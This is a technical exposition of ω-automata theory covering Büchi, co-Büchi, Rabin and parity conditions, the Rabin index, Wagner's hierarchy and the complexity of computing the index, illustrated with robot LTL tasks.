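An obligation can be neither a safety nor a guarantee task. One example is the robot's task of reaching the dock and never entering the stairwell. If the robot waits in the hall forever, it fails, but no finite part of its history proves the failure, so this is not a safety task. It is not a guarantee task either, because a robot that reaches the dock and stays there succeeds, but no finite part of its history proves that it will never enter the stairwell. The car's task of visiting a petrol station exactly once is also an obligation.

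Obligations are exactly the languages that have both a deterministic Büchi and a deterministic co-Büchi automaton. Thomas attributes this result to Staiger and Wagner and derives it from Landweber's criterion. If any loop inside a maximal loop (one that no larger loop contains) is accepting, the Büchi criterion makes the maximal loop accepting, and the co-Büchi criterion then makes every loop inside it accepting. Success therefore depends only on which maximal loop the run ends up in. A run ends up in a maximal loop if it enters that part of the automaton, which is a guarantee condition, and never leaves it, which is a safety condition.

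Automata of this kind are called weak. Wilke points out that each language they recognise has a unique smallest deterministic automaton, up to the names of the states, and that the standard minimisation method for finite words finds it.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three familiar control problems in LTL, each in a different class. Cart-Pole, in which the agent must keep a pole upright, is the safety task G up. Mountain-Car, in which a car must reach a goal, is the guarantee task F goal. Pendulum-Swing-Up, in which the agent must eventually keep a pendulum upright for good, is the persistence task FG up. It is the only one of the three that has no deterministic Büchi automaton. The paper also lists a smaller class, the finitary tasks, which are always decided within a fixed number of steps. An example is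 a ∧ X a, which requires a to hold for the first two steps.

A formula's form can be misleading about its class. G(request → F grant) starts with "always", but it is not a safety task, since a robot that ignores a request can still answer it later. It is a recurrence task because it succeeds exactly when infinitely many moments have no outstanding request. The software library Spot has a function that returns the class of an LTL formula. Gbaguidi Aïsse (2018) notes in *Deciding Persistence or Recurrence Membership in Spot* that this class tells a user whether the formula can be translated into a deterministic Büchi or co-Büchi automaton.

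### Büchi and co-Büchi in one pair

A deterministic Rabin automaton with one pair can recognise a language exactly when that language is the intersection of a deterministic Büchi language and a deterministic co-Büchi language.

One direction follows from the definition of a pair, as Ehlers (2010) observes in *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis*. If one copy of the automaton has the Büchi condition Inf and another has the co-Büchi condition Fin, a run satisfies the pair (Fin, Inf) exactly when both copies accept it.

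For the other direction, take a deterministic Büchi automaton with states P, transition function δ_B and accepting transitions Inf_B, and a deterministic co-Büchi automaton with states Q, transition function δ_C and forbidden transitions Fin_C. Their product has the states P × Q and reads each letter σ in both automata at once:

δ((p, q), σ) = (δ_B(p, σ), δ_C(q, σ)).

Each product transition combines a transition of the Büchi automaton with one of the co-Büchi automaton. It belongs to Inf if its Büchi part is in Inf_B, and to Fin if its co-Büchi part is in Fin_C. Since the product is finite, a transition of either automaton occurs infinitely often exactly when some product transition containing it does. The product run therefore satisfies (Fin, Inf) exactly when both automata accept.

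Suppose the robot must visit the dock infinitely often and eventually stay out of the corridor forever. This task is GF dock ∧ FG ¬corridor. At each step the robot is at the dock, in the corridor or elsewhere, so there are three letters. The Büchi automaton for GF dock and the co-Büchi automaton for FG ¬corridor each need one state, with a transition back to itself for each letter. Their product also has one state and three transitions, with Fin = {corridor} and Inf = {dock}. Any nonempty set of these transitions is a loop.

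| Loop in which the run ends | GF dock | FG ¬corridor | Both, with one Rabin pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dock} | accept | accept | accept |
| {elsewhere} | reject | accept | reject |
| {corridor} | reject | reject | reject |
| {dock, elsewhere} | accept | accept | accept |
| {dock, corridor} | accept | reject | reject |
| {elsewhere, corridor} | reject | reject | reject |
| all three transitions | accept | reject | reject |

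The combined task has neither a deterministic Büchi nor a deterministic co-Büchi automaton. The accepting loop {dock} lies inside the rejecting loop {dock, corridor}, which violates the Büchi criterion. The rejecting loop {elsewhere} lies inside the accepting loop {dock, elsewhere}, which violates the co-Büchi criterion. Adding corridor to {dock, elsewhere} gives a rejecting loop again, so these last two loops and the loop of all three transitions form a nested chain that alternates between rejecting and accepting. The length of such chains determines the Rabin index.

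The languages of deterministic Büchi automata are therefore a proper subset of the languages that need at most one pair, as Hahn and colleagues state. FG dock is enough to prove this, since a co-Büchi condition is a single pair. The corridor task shows that one pair can also express languages that are in neither the Büchi nor the co-Büchi class.

A binary alphabet is enough for an example of this kind. Thomas sets an exercise about a language intended to lie outside both classes. The printed definition requires both 00 and 11 to occur only finitely often, but a deterministic co-Büchi automaton recognizes that language. The exercise works if 00 must instead occur infinitely often and 11 only finitely often.

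### Adding requirements without adding pairs

Any number of one-pair tasks joined by "and" needs only one pair. Manna and Pnueli prove that the recurrence and persistence classes are each closed under intersection. We can therefore combine all the recurrence requirements into one Büchi automaton and all the persistence requirements into one co-Büchi automaton, and take their product.

Co-Büchi automata can be combined in a product that forbids a transition if any of its component transitions is forbidden. For Büchi automata, the product also needs a counter that tracks which requirement to wait for next. The patrol automaton with states W and E works this way, and m states are enough for m rooms. Adding FG ¬kitchen requires a Fin set but no more states.

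The existing pair can also express safety requirements, because every safety language is a recurrence language. If an owner forbids the stairwell, the roof and the boiler room, the automaton needs at most one more state, a trap state with no accepting self-loops.

*A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) uses the same product. It splits a formula into cases, checks the conditions for each case with Büchi and co-Büchi automata, and combines these into an automaton with one Rabin pair per case.

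One can also search for a one-pair automaton directly. Ehlers describes a method by Kupferman and Vardi that treats the search as a problem of designing a finite-state machine. The machine reads the labels one by one and controls two outputs, which we can picture as a lamp and a bell. For a task ψ, it must satisfy

ψ ↔ (FG lamp ∧ GF bell)

on every input. The lamp must eventually stay on and the bell must ring infinitely often if the history fulfils the task, and at least one of these must fail if it does not. Such a machine exists exactly when one Rabin pair is enough. Without the lamp, the same method finds a deterministic Büchi automaton if there is one.

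Ehlers also gives a practical reason for wanting the co-Büchi part. While a hardware system starts up, some components may behave irregularly for a period the designer cannot bound in advance. A requirement of the form FG allows this, as long as the irregular behaviour eventually stops.

Manna and Pnueli show that every reactivity language is a finite union of languages, each of which is the intersection of a recurrence language and a persistence language. For ω-regular languages, each term of the union corresponds to one Rabin pair. They use "simple reactivity" for the union of one recurrence language and one persistence language, which corresponds to a single Streett pair rather than a single Rabin pair. The strong fairness condition GF request → GF grant is an example.

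## The Rabin index and the tasks that need two or more pairs

Strong fairness, GF request → GF grant, is a standard example of a task that a deterministic Rabin automaton with one pair cannot express, however many states it has. The task succeeds if requests eventually stop or if grants recur forever, so it is equivalent to FG ¬request ∨ GF grant. Each half needs one pair, so two pairs are enough.

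The Rabin index of a language is the smallest number of pairs in any deterministic Rabin automaton for it. *Determinization of ω-automata unified* (2011) credits Wagner and Kaminski with showing that this index is a property of the language rather than of any particular automaton. Ehlers also uses "Rabin index" for the number of pairs in a given automaton, which can be larger. Only the empty language has index 0, because an automaton without pairs accepts nothing.

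### Alternating chains

Suppose every step carries exactly one of the labels "request", "grant" and "quiet". A one-state automaton with three transitions can read these words, and every nonempty set of its transitions is a loop. Under strong fairness, three of the loops are nested as follows:

{quiet} ⊂ {quiet, request} ⊂ {quiet, request, grant}.

The first loop is accepting because requests have stopped. Adding requests makes it rejecting, and adding grants makes it accepting again.

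An alternating chain of length n is a sequence of loops L₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Lₙ in which each loop after the first strictly contains the previous one and has the opposite verdict. Landweber's criterion for deterministic Büchi automata rules out chains of length two that start with an accepting loop, and the criterion for co-Büchi automata rules out those that start with a rejecting loop.

### Why each accepting loop in a chain needs its own pair

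Suppose a deterministic Rabin automaton has a chain of loops A ⊂ R ⊂ B, where A and B are accepting and R is rejecting, and a single pair (Fin, Inf) accepts both A and B. Then R contains no transition in Fin, because B contains none, and R contains a transition in Inf, because A does. The pair therefore accepts R, which contradicts the assumption that R is rejecting.

Any two accepting loops in a chain have a rejecting loop between them, so no single Rabin pair can accept both. An automaton that has a chain with k accepting loops needs at least k pairs.

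This argument concerns one automaton, but Wagner proved that all deterministic Muller automata for a language have the same chain structure, as Hugenroth (2021) explains in *Separating Regular Languages over Infinite Words with Respect to the Wagner Hierarchy*. A different automaton for the same language therefore cannot have shorter chains. The proof for a single chain extends the earlier argument about the word (dockⁿ away)^ω. Let the first automaton have the chain L₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Lₙ, and let the second recognise the same language with N states.

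1. Choose a state q on L₁ and a word u that takes the first automaton to q. For each i, choose a word vᵢ that takes it from q through all the transitions of Lᵢ, and no others, back to q.
2. Define w₁ = v₁^N, w₂ = (v₂w₁)^N and, in general, wᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ₋₁)^N.
3. Let the second automaton read u and then wₙ, which consists of N copies of vₙwₙ₋₁. There are N + 1 moments at the start or end of a copy, so the automaton is in the same state at two of them. The transitions it uses in between form a loop Mₙ.
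4. While it goes round Mₙ, the second automaton reads wₙ₋₁, which again consists of N copies of a word. The same reasoning gives a loop Mₙ₋₁ inside Mₙ, and so on down to M₁.

If the second automaton goes round Mᵢ forever, it reads vᵢwᵢ₋₁ repeatedly, and on the same word the first automaton eventually goes round Lᵢ forever. The two automata recognise the same language, so Mᵢ has the same verdict as Lᵢ. Neighbouring loops Mᵢ and Mᵢ₊₁ therefore have opposite verdicts and cannot be equal, so the second automaton has an alternating chain of the same length that starts with the same verdict.

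The chain for strong fairness contains two accepting loops, so every deterministic Rabin automaton for this task has at least two pairs.

### Wagner's theorem

Wagner also proved that the bound is exact: the Rabin index is the largest number of accepting loops in any alternating chain. Wilke and Yoo, in *Computing the Wadge Degree, the Lifschitz Degree, and the Rabin Index*, write this as

index = ⌊(c + 1)/2⌋,

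where c is the length of the longest chain that starts with an accepting loop. For strong fairness, c = 3 and the index is 2. The formula also makes it possible to compute the index, in polynomial time if the automaton lists its accepting loops.

This many pairs are enough because we can turn any deterministic Muller automaton for the language into a parity automaton whose numbers come from the chains.

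1. **Number the loops.** For a loop S, let h(S) be the length of the longest alternating chain that starts with S. If the maximal loop around S is rejecting, give S the number h(S). If it is accepting, give S the number h(S) − 1.
2. **Number the steps.** Let the new automaton follow the Muller automaton and record the order in which its transitions last occurred. When a transition t occurs again, the transitions used since its previous occurrence, together with t, form a loop. Give the step the number of that loop.
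3. **Turn the numbers into pairs.** For each even number, put the steps with that number or a lower one in Inf, and the steps with a lower number in Fin.

The numbering in step 1 has two useful properties. First, a loop S has an even number exactly when it is accepting, because the longest chain from S always ends with the verdict of the maximal loop. Otherwise, we could extend the chain with the maximal loop. Second, a loop that contains S never has a higher number than S, because we can convert any chain that starts with the larger loop into one that starts with S and is at least as long. We put S in front of the chain if the two loops have different verdicts, and replace the larger loop with S if they have the same verdict.

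Suppose the Muller run ends in the loop L. From some point on, every loop recorded in step 2 lies inside L. The recorded loop is L itself each time the run uses the transition of L that has gone unused for longest, which happens infinitely often. The lowest number that appears infinitely often is therefore the number of L, and it is even exactly when L is accepting.

Inside any maximal loop, the even numbers correspond to the accepting loops of a longest chain, so there are at most ⌊(c + 1)/2⌋ of them. Since a run settles in only one maximal loop, we can merge the first pairs of all the maximal loops into one pair, then the second pairs, and so on. This produces a deterministic Rabin automaton with the number of pairs given by Wagner's formula.

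Recording the order of m transitions may take m! states for each original state. Casares and colleagues reduce this number with their alternating cycle decomposition, which arranges the accepting and rejecting loops in trees. The parity automaton they build from it has the fewest states and the fewest priorities of any that can be made by duplicating states of the original.

### Chains for common tasks

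For each of several tasks, the table lists a longest chain that starts with an accepting loop. Each entry shows which facts recur, and "none" means that no fact in the formula does. The facts are independent, so any combination of them can recur.

| Task | Longest chain from an accepting loop | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GF b | b: accept | 1 |
| FG a | a at every step: accept; add steps without a: reject | 1 |
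| GF b ∧ FG ¬a | b: accept; add a: reject | 1 |
| Strong fairness: GF a → GF b | none: accept; add a: reject; add b: accept | 2 |
| k strong-fairness demands together: (GF a₁ → GF b₁) ∧ … ∧ (GF aₖ → GF bₖ) | none: accept; add a₁: reject; add b₁: accept; …; add aₖ: reject; add bₖ: accept | k + 1 |
| At least one of k Rabin pairs: (FG ¬a₁ ∧ GF b₁) ∨ … ∨ (FG ¬aₖ ∧ GF bₖ) | b₁: accept; add a₁: reject; …; add bₖ: accept; add aₖ: reject | k |
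| GR(1): (GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ) | none: accept; add every a: reject; add every g: accept | 2 |

For the k strong-fairness demands, no chain can contain more than k + 1 accepting loops. A rejecting loop violates some demand i, meaning that aᵢ recurs and bᵢ does not. In the next accepting loop of the chain, aᵢ still recurs, so bᵢ must recur too. Every larger loop also has bᵢ recurring, so none of them violates demand i. So at most k rejecting loops can have an accepting loop after them.

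Multiplying out the formula gives a Rabin condition for these demands. Each demand is met if its a stops or its b recurs, so k demands give 2ᵏ cases, with one pair each. Ten demands therefore give 1,024 pairs, although the index is only 11.

The smaller number of pairs requires more states. No Rabin condition on a one-state automaton can express even two demands. The loop in which a₁ and b₂ recur and the loop in which a₂ and b₁ recur are both rejecting, but their union is accepting, which no Rabin condition allows.

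An automaton with k + 1 pairs can keep the k demands in a list and move demand i to the front whenever bᵢ occurs. Eventually, the demands whose b recurs change places only among themselves at the front, and the others stay in fixed positions behind them. Each step of the automaton gets the lowest number that applies, using the positions just before the step:

- 2(k − p) if b occurs for the demand in position p
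- 2(k − p) + 1 if a occurs for the demand in position p
- 2k if neither occurs for any demand

Suppose b recurs for exactly r demands, with r at least 1. These demands occupy the first r positions, and whichever one is in position r eventually moves to the front, so the number 2(k − r) recurs. A lower number can recur only if a recurs for a demand further back. That demand is then violated, and the lowest recurring number is odd. If no b recurs, the run is accepting exactly when every a stops as well, and then only the number 2k recurs. The even numbers 0, 2, …, 2k give k + 1 Rabin pairs. The automaton has k! states, one for each order of the list.

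Such a list is called an index appearance record. *Index appearance record for transforming Rabin automata into parity automata* (2017) uses these records to convert Rabin conditions, which are the negations of conditions like the one here.

The generalised reactivity(1) form, or GR(1), has index 2 however many assumptions and guarantees it contains. Once a loop is large enough for all the assumptions to recur, they continue to recur as it grows. The same is true of the guarantees. The verdict can therefore change at most twice, from accepting to rejecting and back to accepting.

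The two kinds of fairness can lead to very different indices. Suppose a robot cleans 20 rooms, each with a door that may be locked. If the robot must keep cleaning every room provided that all the doors keep being unlocked, the task has index 2. If it must keep cleaning each room whose own door keeps being unlocked, the index is 21. The second requirement is stricter because one permanently locked door exempts the robot from cleaning only that room, not all 20.

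### Combining tasks

Alternating chains also show how joining two tasks with "and" or "or" affects the index. Suppose the tasks have indices j and k, both at least 1, and their automata run side by side as a product automaton. Along a sequence of growing loops in the product, the corresponding loops in each automaton also grow or stay the same, so the first task is accepted in at most j separate stretches of the sequence and the second in at most k.

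If success in either task is enough, there are at most j + k accepting stretches, so the index of the combined task is at most j + k. If both tasks must succeed, only the overlaps between their stretches count. The first overlap involves one stretch from each task, and every later overlap involves at least one new stretch. Only (j − 1) + (k − 1) stretches remain after the first overlap, so the combined index is at most j + k − 1.

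For two tasks of index 1, "and" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which agrees with the product construction for one-pair tasks. Each strong-fairness demand has index 2, so adding another can raise the index by one, and in the table it always does. Independent Rabin pairs joined by "or" also reach the upper bound.

A long specification can have a low index. The index rises when the specification has exceptions that can override one another, for example, when a request cancels a success and a grant restores it.

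"Or" does not always raise the index either. GF a ∨ GF b has index 1, because a single Büchi condition can accept exactly the runs where a or b holds infinitely often.

The same counting method applies to "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" when every assumption and guarantee has index 1. The conjunction of the assumptions still has index 1, as does the conjunction of the guarantees. Along a growing sequence of loops, each conjunction can change at most twice, from false to true and back to false, so there are at most four changes. The longest alternating chain therefore has at most five loops, three of them accepting, and the index is at most 3.

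The following task for a hospital robot reaches this limit:

(GF lift ∧ FG ¬outage) → (GF ward ∧ FG ¬kitchen).

If the lift keeps working and power outages eventually stop, the robot must keep visiting the ward and eventually stay out of the kitchen. A run is accepted when none of the four facts (lift working, ward visit, kitchen visit, outage) recurs, and the verdict changes each time another is made to recur, in that order.

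Ehlers bases a method for designing controllers on this form, which he calls generalised Rabin(1). The method needs at most five parity numbers, or colours, compared with three for GR(1). He also shows that it does not extend to requirements of index 2 or more. Unless P = NP, no fixed number of colours is enough if the number of states grows only polynomially. For automata that must recognise the specification itself, a related limit follows from the k strong-fairness demands, without assumptions about P and NP. Each demand has index 2, but together they have an alternating chain of length 2k + 1, so no fixed number of colours works for all k, even with unlimited states.

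### A hierarchy without a top

The task "satisfy at least one of k Rabin pairs" has index exactly k, so the hierarchy is strict, meaning that for every k there is a task that k pairs can express and k − 1 pairs cannot. *Structural complexity of ω-automata* (Krishnan, Puri and Brayton, 1995) credits this result to Wagner and Kaminski, and Kaminski's paper on the subject is *A classification of ω-regular languages* (1985).

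LTL reaches every level, because the formula for k Rabin pairs is an LTL formula whose length grows in proportion to k if we count each proposition as one symbol. The formula uses 2k propositions, but two labels are enough. For a robot that is always either at the dock or away, a visit of exactly n steps begins after any moment at which

away ∧ X dock ∧ XX dock ∧ … ∧ Xⁿ dock ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ away

holds, where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X. Let the task be that, for some i from 1 to k, visits of exactly 2i − 1 steps recur forever and visits of exactly 2i steps eventually stop. An automaton that counts the length of the current visit can express this with k pairs. Visits of lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2k, added one length at a time, form a chain with k accepting loops, so the index is k.

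LTL's inability to count modulo a number is a separate limit. The language (00)*1^ω, which no LTL formula defines, has index 1.

If the acceptance condition marks states instead of transitions, the index also puts a lower bound on the number of states. Each loop in a chain then contains at least one more state than the loop before it, so a deterministic automaton with n states has no chain longer than n. A deterministic automaton for a language of index k therefore needs at least 2k − 1 states. *Determinization of ω-automata unified* proves a weaker bound, √k − 1 states, that also covers nondeterministic automata. The deterministic bound doesn't apply when the condition marks transitions, because a single state with enough transitions can support k independent pairs.

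Safra's construction gives a better bound for nondeterministic Büchi automata. According to Thomas, it turns an automaton with n states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2n pairs. The language of the original automaton therefore has index at most 2n, so a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for a language of index k needs at least k/2 states.

### Parity numbers and complements

The Rabin index counts only the accepting loops of a chain. The length of the longest chain, which includes the rejecting loops, equals the number of different parity numbers that a deterministic automaton needs within a maximal loop. Casares and colleagues call this number the parity index or Mostowski index, after A. W. Mostowski, who introduced the parity condition in the 1980s. The name "Rabin–Mostowski index" is also used, as in *Generalised Quantifiers Based on Rabin-Mostowski Index* (2026).

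Authors often also give the range of numbers, because it shows the verdicts at the ends of the chains. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* places Büchi automata (range [0, 1]) and co-Büchi automata (range [1, 2]) at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the ranges below, a run is accepting if its lowest recurring number is even.

| Range of parity numbers | Deterministic automata with the same expressive power |
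|---|---|
| [0, 1] | Büchi |
| [1, 2] | co-Büchi |
| [1, 3] | one Rabin pair |
| [0, 2] | one Streett pair |
| [1, 2k + 1] | k Rabin pairs |
| [0, 2k] | k Streett pairs |

The task of returning to the dock forever and eventually staying out of the corridor needs three numbers, and so does strong fairness. The first task has Rabin index 1 because its longest chain is reject, accept, reject, while strong fairness has Rabin index 2 because its longest chain is accept, reject, accept.

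Complementing a language swaps the verdicts in every chain, so the Rabin index of the complement is the largest number of rejecting loops in a chain of the original language. This is also the smallest number of Streett pairs needed for the original language. Since verdicts alternate along a chain, the numbers of accepting and rejecting loops in it differ by at most one, and so do the Rabin indices of a language and its complement. For example, the task of keeping ten independent strong-fairness promises has index 11, and the task of breaking at least one of them has index 10.

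The hierarchy depends on determinism, because nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise every ω-regular language. Some restricted forms of nondeterminism remove the need for extra pairs even when an agent acts in an MDP.

### The same levels in topology

The levels can also be described using topology instead of automata. The distance between two different infinite words is defined as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the first position at which they differ. A set of words is open if every word in it has a finite prefix that guarantees membership. The open ω-regular languages are the guarantee languages, such as F dock.

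A Gδ set is an intersection of countably many open sets. For example, GF dock is the intersection, over all n, of the open sets "the robot is at the dock at some step after n". The Gδ sets are exactly the sets lim U, so the ω-regular Gδ sets are the recurrence languages, which have deterministic Büchi automata.

Now take a deterministic parity automaton with the numbers 1 to 2k + 1. Let Gᵢ be the set of words on which some number no greater than i recurs. Each Gᵢ is a Gδ set, and G₁ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ … ⊆ G₂ₖ. The lowest recurring number is 2i exactly when the word belongs to G₂ᵢ but not to G₂ᵢ₋₁, so the automaton accepts the language

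(G₂ ∖ G₁) ∪ (G₄ ∖ G₃) ∪ … ∪ (G₂ₖ ∖ G₂ₖ₋₁).

Each difference corresponds to one Rabin pair, in which G₂ᵢ says that Inf recurs and G₂ᵢ₋₁ that Fin does.

Sets built from nested Gδ sets in this way form the difference hierarchy over Gδ sets, whose finite levels together contain exactly the Boolean combinations of Gδ sets. *The Hausdorff-Kuratowski hierarchy of ω-regular languages and a hierarchy of Muller automata* (1992) studies this classification alongside a classification of automata. Vishnikin (2026) notes in *On omega-powers of infinite difference rank* that every ω-regular language is at a finite level.

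Vishnikin also shows that this can fail for languages no finite automaton recognises. He constructs a set V of finite words for which V^ω, the set of endless sequences of nonempty words from V, lies above all the finite levels. V cannot be regular, because V^ω would then be ω-regular.

For ω-regular languages, allowing Gδ sets that no finite automaton recognises does not lower the number of differences, because the topological levels match the levels defined by chains. Wagner (1979), in *On omega-regular sets*, classified these languages by the structure of their automata, by reductions between languages and by topological difficulty, and found that the three classifications coincide or are at least comparable.

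### Wagner's finer hierarchy

F dock, GF dock and FG dock have the same Rabin index, although they belong to different classes in Manna and Pnueli's classification. Wagner's hierarchy distinguishes languages with the same index by also recording how a run can move between maximal loops.

Hugenroth describes it using superchains. An (m, n)-superchain is a sequence of n alternating chains, each of length m. The automaton can move from each chain to the next, and the chains start alternately with accepting and rejecting loops. A language's level is determined by the largest possible m and then the largest possible n for that m.

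The length m has to come first because any chain of length m + 1 produces superchains of unlimited length from chains of length m. Removing the longer chain's largest loop leaves a chain of length m that starts with one verdict, and removing its smallest loop instead leaves one that starts with the other. Both lie inside the same maximal loop, so a run can move back and forth between them any number of times.

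| Task | Longest superchain | (m, n) |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬stairwell | accept, then reject | (1, 2) |
| F dock | reject, then accept | (1, 2) |
| F dock ∧ G ¬stairwell | reject, then accept, then reject | (1, 3) |
| GF dock | reject ⊂ accept | (2, 1) |
| FG dock | accept ⊂ reject | (2, 1) |
| GF dock ∧ FG ¬corridor | reject ⊂ accept ⊂ reject | (3, 1) |

In the table, "then" means the run moves to another maximal loop, and ⊂ means one loop contains another. A robot that has not reached the dock is failing for the moment. It succeeds if it reaches the dock and fails for good if it later enters the stairwell. The verdict changes at most twice, so n is 3. The verdict for GF dock can change without limit, because a robot that has stopped returning to the dock can always start again.

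For each (m, n), Wagner distinguishes three classes. If all the longest superchains start with a chain whose smallest loop is rejecting, the language is in class C. If they all start with a chain whose smallest loop is accepting, it is in class D. If both kinds occur, it is in class E, which is closed under complement. Languages with deterministic Büchi automata form class C for (2, 1), and those with deterministic co-Büchi automata form class D for (2, 1).

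This hierarchy agrees with Wadge reducibility, a general way to compare sets of infinite words. A language K is Wadge reducible to a language M if some continuous function maps words in K to words in M, and words outside K to words outside M. Continuous means that each letter of the output depends only on a finite prefix of the input. Two languages are in the same Wadge degree if each is reducible to the other. Wilke and Yoo point out that the languages with a given Rabin index form a union of Wadge degrees, so languages in the same degree have the same Rabin index.

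## Telling the task's index from the automaton's number of pairs

A program that translates a task into a deterministic Rabin automaton may produce more pairs than the task needs, so the number of pairs in its output is only an upper bound on the task's Rabin index. The gap can be large.

Suppose a robot must eventually stay within range of one of two radio masts forever, and either mast will do. Let g0 hold when the first mast is in range and g1 when the second is. The task is FG g0 ∨ FG g1, which researchers also use in a grid world for reinforcement learning.

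### Two pairs or two states

A one-state automaton for this task has four transitions, one for each letter: "only g0", "only g1", "both" and "neither". The obvious Rabin condition has one pair per mast. In both pairs, Inf contains all four transitions. Fin is {only g1, neither} for the first mast and {only g0, neither} for the second.

One pair is not enough on this single state. The pair would have to accept the loop {only g0} and the loop {only g1}, so Inf would contain both transitions and Fin neither. It would then also accept the union of the two loops, in which the robot switches between the masts forever.

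The index is nevertheless 1. A loop is rejecting if g0 and g1 each fail somewhere in it, so any larger loop that contains it is also rejecting. The longest chain that starts with an accepting loop therefore has length 2, and Wagner's formula gives ⌊3/2⌋ = 1.

An automaton with one pair can track one mast at a time, using two states, B0 and B1. It stays in B0 while g0 holds and moves to B1 when it reads a letter without g0. It then stays in B1 while g1 holds and moves back to B0 when g1 fails. Fin contains the moves between the two states, and Inf contains every transition.

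To check this, suppose first that the automaton accepts. It then changes state only finitely often, so it eventually stays in B0 or in B1. It can stay in B0 forever only if g0 holds from then on, and in B1 only if g1 does, so the task succeeds.

Suppose the task succeeds because g0 holds from some moment on. If the automaton is in B0 at that moment, it never leaves. If it is in B1, it either stays there forever or moves to B0 and never leaves. In both cases it changes state at most once more, so it accepts. The same argument works for g1.

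The automaton is deterministic because the letters it has read determine its current bet. It can lose a bet and still accept, since only an endless series of lost bets leads to rejection.

With m masts, a one-state automaton needs m pairs, because no pair can accept the loops for two different masts. An automaton with m states that checks the masts in turn needs only one pair. With one pair, m states are also necessary. If the robot stays in range of mast i alone, the automaton ends up in some cycle, and cycles for different masts cannot share a state, because the single pair would then wrongly accept their union. The index of a ten-mast task is therefore 1, whether its automaton has one state and ten pairs or ten states and one pair.

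### How hard it is to find the index

The time needed to compute the index depends on how the automaton describes its accepting loops.

A parity automaton makes the calculation easy. Carton and Maceiras (1999) show in *Computing the Rabin Index of a Parity Automaton* that O(n²c) time is enough for n states and c letters. One way to find the longest alternating chain in a maximal loop C is as follows:

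1. Find the lowest parity number in C, which determines whether C is accepting.
2. Delete everything in C with that number and split the rest into maximal loops.
3. Find the longest chain in each of these smaller loops by the same method, and add one to its length if the smaller loop and C have opposite verdicts.
4. The largest result is the length for C. If no loops remain after step 2, the length is 1.

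This works because a loop inside C with the opposite verdict cannot contain C's lowest number. If the numbers are on the states, each round deletes at least one state, so there are at most n rounds, and each takes time proportional to the number of transitions, nc.

Carton and Maceiras also show that one can renumber a parity automaton to use as few parity numbers as its language allows, without adding states. They use "Rabin index" for this minimum number of parity values, not for the number of pairs, so strong fairness has index 3 by their count and 2 by Wagner's.

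For a Muller automaton that lists its accepting loops, Wilke and Yoo compute the index in O(f²qb) time, where f is the number of accepting loops, q the number of states and b the number of letters. The automaton may have exponentially many rejecting loops, so the algorithm cannot list them all. Instead, it works inwards from the largest accepting loops. Let c(P) be the length of the longest chain that starts with the accepting loop P. It is 1 if P is a maximal loop, and 2 if no larger loop is accepting but P lies inside a rejecting one. For any other P, let k be the largest value of c among the larger accepting loops that contain P. Then c(P) is k + 2 if there is a rejecting loop between P and one of the loops with value k, and k otherwise.

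With their main lemma, the algorithm can test for a rejecting loop between two accepting loops without searching through all the candidates. The test extends the inner loop by a shortest detour that stays within the outer one. If the extended loop is rejecting, the test has found what it was looking for. If it is accepting and smaller than the outer loop, the test looks for a second minimal extension that does not contain the first. By the lemma, if the second extension is accepting too, there is no rejecting loop in between. The algorithm has to try the smallest outer loops first, because the lemma assumes that easier cases have already been ruled out.

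The problem is much harder for a Rabin automaton. Krishnan, Puri and Brayton prove in *Structural complexity of ω-automata* that finding the Rabin index from a deterministic Rabin automaton is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Deciding whether the index is at least k is in NP, because a chain with k accepting loops is a short proof that can be checked quickly against the pairs.

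Wilke and Yoo attribute the difference to the length of the input. A few pairs can describe a huge number of accepting loops. For example, a one-state automaton with ten pairs and twenty transitions, in which each Fin and each Inf contains a single transition that is in no other set, has 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527 accepting loops. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the length of a list of the accepting loops may therefore take exponential time in the number of pairs.

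The hard part is choosing the order of the pairs. Each accepting loop in a chain needs its own pair, and once we fix which pair accepts which loop, the chain is easy to find. We take the largest loops that avoid the Fin set of the outermost pair, then the largest rejecting loops inside those, and so on inwards. With h pairs, there are at most hᶜ ways to choose the pairs for c accepting loops, which is polynomial in h when c is constant, but there are h! ways to order all the pairs.

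Krishnan and colleagues show that it can be decided in polynomial time whether the index equals a given constant, and also whether it equals h, the automaton's number of pairs. If it equals h, no automaton for the task can have fewer pairs. The hardness result therefore matters little for an automaton with two or three pairs.

### A tree of loops

The alternating cycle decomposition of Casares and colleagues shows the index of a language together with the conditions that its automaton can carry. It has one tree for each maximal loop, built as follows:

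1. Put the maximal loop at the root.
2. Below a rejecting loop, put the largest accepting loops inside it.
3. Below an accepting loop, put the largest rejecting loops inside it.
4. Stop when a loop contains no loop with the opposite verdict.

In the one-state automaton for the two masts, the root contains all four transitions and is rejecting. The largest accepting loops inside it are {only g0, both} and {only g1, both}. Neither contains a rejecting loop, so the tree ends there.

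The parity index of the language is the height of the tallest tree, which is 2 here. Because the root is rejecting, the range is [1, 2], which corresponds to a co-Büchi automaton. The Rabin index is the largest number of accepting loops on any branch, which is 1 here.

The tree also shows whether a different type of condition could replace the present one on the same states and transitions. For each state, we keep only the loops that pass through it. A Rabin condition is possible exactly when no accepting loop has more than one child among the loops kept for any state. If two rejecting children of an accepting loop share a state, their union is also a loop, and it must be accepting because each child is already as large as a rejecting loop inside the parent can be. Under a Rabin condition, the union of two rejecting loops that share a state is always rejecting. A Streett condition is possible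 exactly when no rejecting loop has more than one child, and a parity condition when no loop of either kind does.

In the mast automaton, the accepting loops have no children, so a Rabin condition is possible, but the rejecting root has two children, which rules out Streett and parity conditions. The table compares this automaton with two tasks on the two-state dock automaton, whose transitions are stay, leave, return and roam.

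| Automaton and task | Tree | Parity range | Rabin condition | Streett condition | States after conversion to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast automaton: FG g0 ∨ FG g1 | all four: reject; below it, {only g0, both} and {only g1, both}: accept | [1, 2] | possible | impossible | 2 |
| Dock automaton: the pair ({roam}, {leave}) | all four: reject; below it, {stay, leave, return}: accept; below that, {stay}: reject | [1, 3] | possible | possible | 2 |
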